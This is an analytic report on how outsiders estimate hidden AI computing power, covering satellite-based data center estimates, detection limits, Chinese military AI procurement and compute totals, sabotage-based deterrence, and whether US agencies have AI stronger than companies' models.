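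Epoch estimates the computers' power use from the site's cooling capacity, lowering the figure because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. It then divides this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, to estimate the number of chips. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch infers it from the site's owner and opening date. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

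An estimate of a data center's computing capacity based on its power can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, 23% as much as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. But because Huawei's chips are less efficient, the campus has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. An outsider who assumed that both used the same chips would have overestimated the campus's capacity by a factor of three.

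Even the cooling estimate can be off by a factor of two in either direction, because the same equipment can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. A site that Epoch puts at 100 megawatts might have 50 or 200. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it, and Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of the comparison figures after finding larger errors, so they are not a fully independent test.

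Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts because researchers mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external fans, so the method can fail even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

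Specialists disagree about how useful such images are. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. The paper, whose author had worked on Epoch's project, agrees that satellite images can't show chips but argues that they can confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Epoch's estimates are accurate mostly because it can combine images with permits and company statements. A classified site may have neither, so the margin of error for such a site is at least a factor of two.

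### What Epoch's 15% meant

Epoch's database began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that they held 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of the roughly 15 million that customers had received worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly reported the 15% as a share of all the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten later applied the same 15% to their total of 20.2 million, which would put 3 million in the database, but 2.5 million is only about 12% of that total.

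Under either calculation, the percentage is the share that Epoch had catalogued. The other 85% was missing because Epoch had started with a few of the largest sites in one country, not because it was hidden. Coverage rose as Epoch added more sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 44% of the world's AI computing by September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and Epoch AI now lists 99 sites.

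Much of the remaining 54% is probably in places where Epoch has looked less. Epoch focuses on large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and most of the sites in its database are in the United States. Treating everything outside the database as possible secret computing would repeat the mistake of the Air Force's intelligence chief, who in 1961 took gaps in American coverage as a sign of undiscovered Soviet missiles.

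The two counts also partly depend on each other. Epoch gets its 46% by comparing the computing in its database with the world total from its chip sales estimates. It also uses its data center estimates to work out how many chips xAI owned, and its ownership estimates to guess which chips are in a building. An error in one count can therefore carry over into the other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

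### Why detection fails near 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit on Clymer's classifier, which detected every larger site in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, including a university cluster. Four misses are too few to locate a limit precisely. A classifier that detected half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also contained no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might have worked well at 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites it detected, which makes its perfect score there hard to judge.

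Cooling towers are better evidence of larger sites. They make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about that much cooling. Such a site fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, and a tower on a building that small would be unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

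Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Data centers draw nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But at 10 megawatts, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run constantly. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough to check one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of American businesses use similar amounts of power. If a test wrongly flagged just 1% of a million ordinary customers, investigators would have 10,000 false leads.

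Recognizing a data center in a given image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs. Epoch warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts. So 10 megawatts is best read as the size of the smallest site that careful analysts could probably recognize if they knew where to look. Some sites above that size may still not have been found.

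Deliberate concealment weakens all of these signals, but no public test has measured by how much. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public research does. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a determined government might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that rests on informed guesses about both the effect of concealment and the agencies' methods.

### What a hidden site could train

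The number of chips a hidden project has limits how large a model it could train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% efficiency, 10,000 of them running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A million chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

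| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 3 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁶ | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times as much |

In three months, a site at the detection limit could therefore do about one-sixteenth of the computation used to train Grok 4. To match Grok 4 in that time, a hidden project would need about 160,000 chips, well above the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might conceal.

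Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run, but developers seldom publish how much computing their runs use. Epoch finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs today would be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A 10,000-chip project would use about 1/160 as much computing, which would put it a little over three years behind the trend. Even a secret program with a million hidden chips would not clearly be ahead.

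The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The figure of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit calculations, but Epoch believes most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. A secret team might also train for a year instead of 90 days. With both changes and the same 40% efficiency, 10,000 chips would produce about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is eight times the earlier maximum and half of Grok 4's total.

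A secret program also has few users to serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and running models for customers. That left fewer than 900,000 for research. A hidden program with a million H100-equivalents and no customers would have had more computing for research than OpenAI did.

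But such a program would be very hard to hide in one place. A million H100-equivalents is about the size of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the second-largest AI data center that Epoch knows of. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site that size would cost around $38 billion, more than three times what the United States spent on all its codebreaking programs in 2012. A 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million, close to the $360 million that the NSA requested for the unexplained "program C" in its leaked 2013 budget. So a large agency could plausibly pay for the smaller site without revealing its purpose, but the larger one would be hard for a legislature to overlook.

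### Secret work in known data centers

Both counts are weakest when a secret project uses someone else's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but the owners often aren't the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The building and its fans would have looked the same from above before and after the deal. Outsiders know the user changed because the deal became public, but a government could classify a similar contract.

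Chips whose owners are known but whose uses are not leave far more room for secret work than chips with no known owner. Epoch's central estimates for five leading developers add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of the 12 to 16 million then running. The other 6 to 10 million served cloud customers, ranked advertisements and social media posts, or ran other companies' models, but Epoch can't say in detail who used them. Its 90% range for Google DeepMind alone runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, and that 1.5 million spread is larger than the entire unexplained remainder in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

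Electricity use would not reveal such a project either. A project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up less than 1% of Colossus 2. Data centers typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity because some machines are idle or under maintenance, so an extra 1% would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Only the owner's records would reliably show the work.

Chip counts therefore constrain some countries much more than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companses own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. In a country with few chips, the national total limits how large any secret program could be. The US total is so large that it rules out almost nothing, so it is more useful to estimate how much of the companies' computing power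 the government can use.

A project can also spread its training over several sites. Companies have usually trained large models on chips in the same building or campus, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that newer methods, which need less communication, will allow the same computing to be done in smaller facilities. Ten sites of 1 megawatt have as many chips as one site of 10 megawatts, but each is too small for satellites to detect reliably. However, every additional site gives outsiders another chance to discover the project. If each of the ten sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery, outsiders would have a 40% chance of finding at least one.

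### Better methods and small experiments

The 10-megawatt limit comes from the size of cooling equipment, so it will not shrink if developers learn to train models with fewer chips. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a project could match Grok 4 with one-sixteenth of the computing after 32 months. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents might produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in 90 days around early 2028. Newer chips add to the problem because they do more work per watt. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, a 10-megawatt site would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

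This trend matters for proposed treaties that would limit AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with specific limits. Two would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a third would set the limit at 10²⁵, and the strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would set it at 10²⁴. On the same assumptions as before, a 90-day run would need about 320,000 chips to exceed the loosest limit, 3,200 to exceed the middle one and 320 to exceed the strictest. Satellites have a good chance of revealing a site with 320,000 chips but almost no chance of revealing one with 320. Governments that wanted the strictest limit would have to track chips from the factory onward, because they could not count on finding a small site later.

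Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking AI chips could work, since a few factories make them and inspectors could follow each chip to a monitored building. But tracking new chips would not find the ones already sold, and a treaty that counts only AI chips would miss consumer graphics cards, which developers may increasingly be able to use.

Research into better methods is the hardest work to detect because it can need very few chips. With 100 H100-equivalents in a single container, a team could do about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, roughly what OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. That is enough to train many smaller models and compare how quickly they learn with and without a new technique. If the team found a way to cut the computing needed for training by a factor of ten, a site with 10,000 chips could do training that would take everyone else 100,000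 chips.

The number of chips still limits what the team can do next. A technique that helps small models may fail on large ones, so the team would eventually have to test it at a larger scale. Frontier research also takes a lot of computing. Epoch estimates that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. A secret group with a few hundred chips could discover something important, as GCHQ did with no special equipment, and still be unable to build a frontier model with it.

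## China's military AI seen through procurement notices and chip estimates

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes thousands of notices asking companies for AI products or announcing who won a contract. Outsiders can learn from these notices what the PLA wants AI for, which they cannot learn by counting chips or data centers. But the notices seldom show whether a product arrived or worked, and the most sensitive purchases are missing. Estimates of China's total computing power help outsiders judge how large a secret training run could be.

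### How analysts read the notices

The main studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, treated requirements, inquiries and invitations to bid as evidence of what the PLA wanted, and contract awards as evidence of what it was getting. They collected 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. They searched 18,354 public equipment awards for 14 terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and removed 180 of the 523 matches because they had little to do with AI. Some military education contracts, for example, had matched the word "learning".

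That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards. Of these, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles and 63 were for intelligence and surveillance. The contracts with a listed price averaged $240,000.

Fedasiuk and colleagues applied the 1.9% to an equipment budget of about $86 billion and concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CSET presents this as a floor, since secret projects would add to it. But the 1.9% is a share of the number of contracts, not their value, so true spending could have been below $1.6 billion if AI contracts were smaller than average. The 205 contracts with prices add up to only about $49 million.

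McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They sorted notices both by title keywords and with a language model, and a person resolved disagreements between the two. Their keywords included "data", "software" and "server", so comparing their total with the 343 contracts of 2020 wouldn't measure growth. In their data, awards rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although they report the increase as 16%.

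State-owned defense companies were still the largest suppliers. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company, and state-owned companies' contracts averaged $747,340. But 243 of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were "nontraditional vendors", which won 764 contracts averaging $170,048.

McFaul and colleagues define a nontraditional vendor as a company that does not report being state-owned, so the label depends on what companies disclose. The sample probably also makes the PLA look more reliant on such companies than it is. The PLA uses public tenders partly to reach companies it has not worked with before, and winning one can lead to invitation-only contracts that outsiders never see.

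### What the PLA asked for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They used a language model to translate the requests and read a large subset themselves. Many requests were for systems to help commanders make decisions, combine data from different sensors or find submarines. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes.

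Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by use because many were too vague to classify. For example, several requests about objects in space used a Chinese phrase that can mean either choosing a target to attack or detecting an object in an image. Some of the "algorithms" for tracking satellites may have been ordinary orbital mechanics, but Probasco and colleagues included the doubtful cases.

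They also assumed that requests for ocean monitoring had a military or security purpose because the PLA made them. That is reasonable, and outsiders at least know the buyer, which they didn't with Iraq's aluminum tubes. But armed forces also need weather forecasts and safe shipping, so a military buyer does not prove that a product will help find or attack an enemy.

### What classified tenders leave out

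About a quarter of the notices that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected were marked confidential or secret. The share varied greatly by type of notice.

| Type of notice, April–November 2020 | Total | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5,620 | 52% |
| Invitations to bid | 10,691 | 30% |
| Contract awards | 21,086 | 12% |
| Inquiries | 12,931 | 5% |

The public sample is therefore least complete for requirements, the notices that most directly show what the PLA lacks. Outsiders can sometimes see a confidential notice's title. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that the PLA's procurement website had listed a "procurement plan for airborne laser attack pod" and marked it confidential. The table also can't include contracts that the PLA never listed.

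Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most expensive AI projects are probably classified, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. If the PLA were training a frontier model in secret, it would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers, so the lack of a public tender is almost no evidence against such a project.

Access to the notices has also become less reliable. The PLA launched its procurement website partly to help private companies enter the defense market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. War on the Rocks reports that China's internet regulator released measures in February 2025 to control military information online. That November, the PLA briefly posted notices barring four universities from some of its procurement, according to the Asia Society (2025). Probasco and colleagues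 withheld citations to individual documents, and the requests they studied are no longer online, so their interpretations are hard to check.

CSET's researchers have still found revealing notices published after February 2025. But if the number of AI notices falls in the next few years, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the PLA is buying less or publishing less.

### One request for sixteen chips

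In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls bar from sale to China. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the laboratory wanted them for "electromagnetic-characterization modeling" and "infrared-characterization modeling", using language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. These terms probably refer to predicting how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Fedasiuk and colleagues found in 2021 that the PLA struggled to get radar data for recognizing targets, so the laboratory may have wanted to simulate such data instead.

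The request is strong evidence of interest, because the laboratory named a specific chip, two models and a purpose, and had little reason to invite bids for something it did not want.

The request is much weaker evidence of a purchase. To establish one, an outsider would need an award notice for the same project and ideally a delivery record, because a supplier can win a contract and then fail to obtain banned chips. McFaul and Bresnick don't report an award for this request. They also write that they cannot assess from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. The request shows that at least one laboratory was willing to try to buy them, but not that the PLA as a whole depends on them.

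Even if the chips arrived, the request would not show that the PLA had fielded anything, because a research laboratory might use them for a study that never reaches a combat unit. Outsiders have better evidence that the PLA has fielded the TB-001, a combat drone made by the private company Sichuan Tengden. McFaul and colleagues report that the PLA's Rocket Force has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

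Outsiders also can't tell from the request how well the system would perform, but the chips limit what the laboratory could build. At 40% efficiency, sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, which is one ten-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4 and far too little to train a frontier model. But sixteen chips would be plenty for running the larger of the two models and adapting it with military data. Its 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on two H100s. To judge the result, an outsider would need to test it on real sensor readings, which the PLA would almost certainly keep secret.

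The request fits a wider pattern. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA units seeking DeepSeek's models for translating documents, controlling groups of drones and practicing cyberattacks. They conclude that China's commercial laboratories, not its government, build the country's most capable models. The notices support the claim that the PLA adapts commercial models. They can't rule out a better model in a classified program, because the units that publish these requests might not have access to it.

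### How much computing China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The estimate adds up four sources.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
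| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. That would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 2.2 million to 4 million.

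The estimate for legal purchases has the narrowest range because Nvidia and its competitor AMD publish their sales. The estimate for smuggled chips has the widest range relative to its size. ChinaTalk produced its smuggling estimate by assigning a range to each unknown quantity, drawing random values 200,000 times and measuring the spread of the results. It raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

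Trade data offer a partial check because the exporting and importing countries should both record each shipment. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs agencies can also value or classify the same goods differently. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion would buy about 128,000. That is less than half of Epoch AI's low estimate, so if even that estimate is right, most of the smuggling took other routes or left no gap in the trade data.

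The figure for Chinese-made chips depends on whether they perform as advertised. Huawei's two main chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk considers their real performance an open question. The unit of measurement can also be ambiguous. A comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones.

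Remote access is the largest source and one of the hardest to measure, because cloud companies do not disclose how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up known data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowed for undiscovered ones. It argues that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs. A reader objected that the chips exchanging data during training would all be in the same foreign building, so their distance from China would matter little, and this seems right. He thinks restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are the larger obstacle.

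These differences help explain why published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing vary. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% covers chips owned by Chinese companies, excluding smuggled ones. Its newer estimate of about 10%, based on customs records, covers chips that have ended up in China since 2022. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 14% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. This share is higher because it also includes chips in other countries.

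Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### What satellites show at Horinger

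The Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is much easier to measure than smuggling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the campus building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Two more followed in May and August 2026, bringing the campus to about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the campus's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

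Researchers judged that a building was operating based on signs such as water vapor above its cooling towers, cars parked outside and colored streaks that spinning fans left in the images. They had to assume which chips were inside and how full the racks were. For the racks, they used a reported district-wide occupancy rate of about 76%.

At 40% efficiency, the campus could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, half of what xAI used to train Grok 4. But satellite images cannot show whether the PLA uses any of the chips.

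### Whether the total limits a secret project

According to ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. A secret project that used all of them for 90 days could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is close to the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the largest training runs would use today if growth has followed its past trend. A hidden Chinese project is therefore very unlikely to be far ahead of American companies through training compute alone.

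The total number of chips in China is much less useful for ruling out a smaller but still important project. A program with 10% of those chips could match Grok 4's training in about 90 days. ChinaTalk's ranges put that 10% at 115,000 to 300,000 chips. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is more than a million H100-equivalents, several times the size of such a project. Smugglers also have reason to hide where the chips went, which would help a secret program avoid detection.

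A project that large would also need more than twice as many chips as Horinger has today, so the PLA would have to build a site that satellites could probably find, spread the chips over many sites, or take over space in existing data centers. It would take scarce chips away from Chinese companies, whose staff might notice and talk.

Chips abroad ease that shortage. If Chinese companies move civilian work to Malaysia, they free chips at home for the government. Chips at home matter because a military planner would be reluctant to train a secret model in a foreign data center, where the owner might discover it. PLA units have also tried to rent computing power. In July 2024, one asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia chips.

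National chip estimates therefore constrain secret PLA projects to train a frontier model from scratch, the kind of project for which there is the least evidence. They place no useful limit on the projects that appear repeatedly in procurement notices, in which a unit adapts a commercial model with a few servers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Misjudging a rival's program could be especially dangerous if governments threatened to attack one another's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose relying on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one country tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, its rivals would sabotage the project. Their methods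 might range from cyberattacks on the training run to missile strikes on the data center. The three argue that no government would try to gain dominance this way, because each would expect to be sabotaged. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat works only if rivals can see a project in time and recognize what it is. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may not be able to. A government that relies on signs such as chips and data centers can miss an advance in methods and fail to act, or it can mistake an ordinary project for a threatening one and might attack it.

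Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say governments would begin with espionage, using intelligence agencies to learn the details of a rival's project before deciding whether to sabotage it. They also suggest that inspections could reduce the risk of mistakes. Espionage is better than satellites for this purpose because an insider can explain what a building full of chips is for. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, but an American double agent also fed Soviet intelligence false reports about biological weapons.

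Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a government is watching 100 large foreign AI projects, and 10 of them are secret attempts to build superintelligence. If its agencies correctly identify 80% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they will raise 17 alarms, of which 9 will be false. If the government attacked every flagged project, more than half of its attacks would hit the wrong projects, and two real attempts would continue.

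Deterrence does not require perfect detection, since a government might hold back if it saw even a moderate chance that rivals would find and destroy its project. But the same threat gives it a reason to hide the project better, for example by dividing the work among ordinary commercial data centers. That would also give rivals more reason to suspect civilian sites.

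## Does the US government have stronger AI than the companies?

Chip counts rule out very little in the United States, but outsiders can learn more about American agencies from what officials tell reporters, companies' lawsuits against the government and letters published by members of Congress. As of early December 2026, this evidence makes it unlikely that any US agency has a general-purpose model better than the best ones inside AI companies. An agency is more likely to be ahead at a particular job, such as breaking into foreign networks, for which it has data and experience that the companies lack.

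### Commercial models on classified networks

The AI models known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks come from companies. Until early 2026, Anthropic was the only supplier, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). The military used Anthropic's tools in Maven, a system that helps analyze intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides fell out over who could limit the use of its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), recounts that Defense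 Secretary Pete Hegseth compared Anthropic to Raytheon, which does not tell the military how to use its missiles. When Anthropic refused to give way, he declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its classified networks over six months, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in September.

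Meanwhile, on 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight other companies on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the move away from Anthropic at about 90% complete on 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month earlier, officials had told the Times that close to 100% of the affected systems had switched. The figures may measure different things, and outsiders cannot check either.

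The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's models anyway. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency had Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had withheld it from the public. Officials later told the Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos to test the military's defenses and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. One recently departed official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to a newer version in June during a dispute over export controls.

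Hacking is one of the NSA's specialties, yet senior officials argued for an exception to keep access to a product made by a company their own department had banned. This is strong evidence that the NSA had no better model of its own for this work, at least none that the officials involved knew about.

### Slow tools and scarce chips

Officials give conflicting accounts of how well government tools keep up with commercial ones. One told the Times that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Another told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems.

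Both could be right, because the second official was mostly describing the software around the model. The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. One person's estimate of a twelvefold difference is therefore weak evidence of how good the government's models are.

The claim that a chip shortage limits AI at the CIA and NSA comes from another New York Times article, published in May 2026 and reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Current and former officials told the Times that the newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and that a shortage of these chips had hampered the agencies' efforts to test or use those versions on classified networks. The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, in data centers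 physically separate from the ones that serve the public. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to grant. Even with that money, building new data centers would take a long time. The White House was also redirecting another $800 million to get computing power sooner.

These officials were anonymous, and people who want a larger budget have a reason to describe a shortage. The White House complained about "unverified claims" but would not discuss the shortage. The officials also may not have known about a separate, more secret facility. Still, if the government already had a large hidden cluster, it could have lent some of it to the CIA and NSA.

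At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the $9 billion requested would buy about 240 megawatts of data centers, or roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents. That is about one-seventh of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If the agencies used all of these chips for training, they could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is more than xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, but about one-seventh of what the largest training runs would use today if training compute has kept growing at its past rate.

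### Reasons to suspect a hidden lead

Agencies have secretly been ahead of public research before, most clearly in codebreaking. They also have large budgets. The Times reported that the Pentagon, CIA, NSA and other agencies had already spent billions of dollars on AI, for purposes ranging from more autonomous weapons to testing whether hostile AI systems could crack nuclear codes.

The agencies also have data that no company can lawfully get, such as decades of intercepted messages. The NSA claims on its website to have decades of AI expertise and exceptional technical talent, but much of that experience must predate today's large language models, so it is weak evidence that the agency can build a better one than the companies can.

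Early access to company models may also give the government an advantage. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to every commercial model. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said in May that it would be "insane" to deny the agency the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

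Early access can put an agency ahead of the public, by up to 30 days under the June executive order, but not ahead of the company that built the model. The kind of access affects what the agency can do in that time. The NSA might use a model through a service the company runs, install a copy on government computers or only test its security. To train the model further on secret intercepts, the agency would need a copy it could modify or a company willing to do the training on classified computers.

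### Who has the chips and the people

Companies have most of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 large AI computing systems worldwide. Companies' share of these systems' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The public sector figure includes every government in the data, so the US government's share is smaller still.

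The public sector is also falling further behind. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles about every two years.

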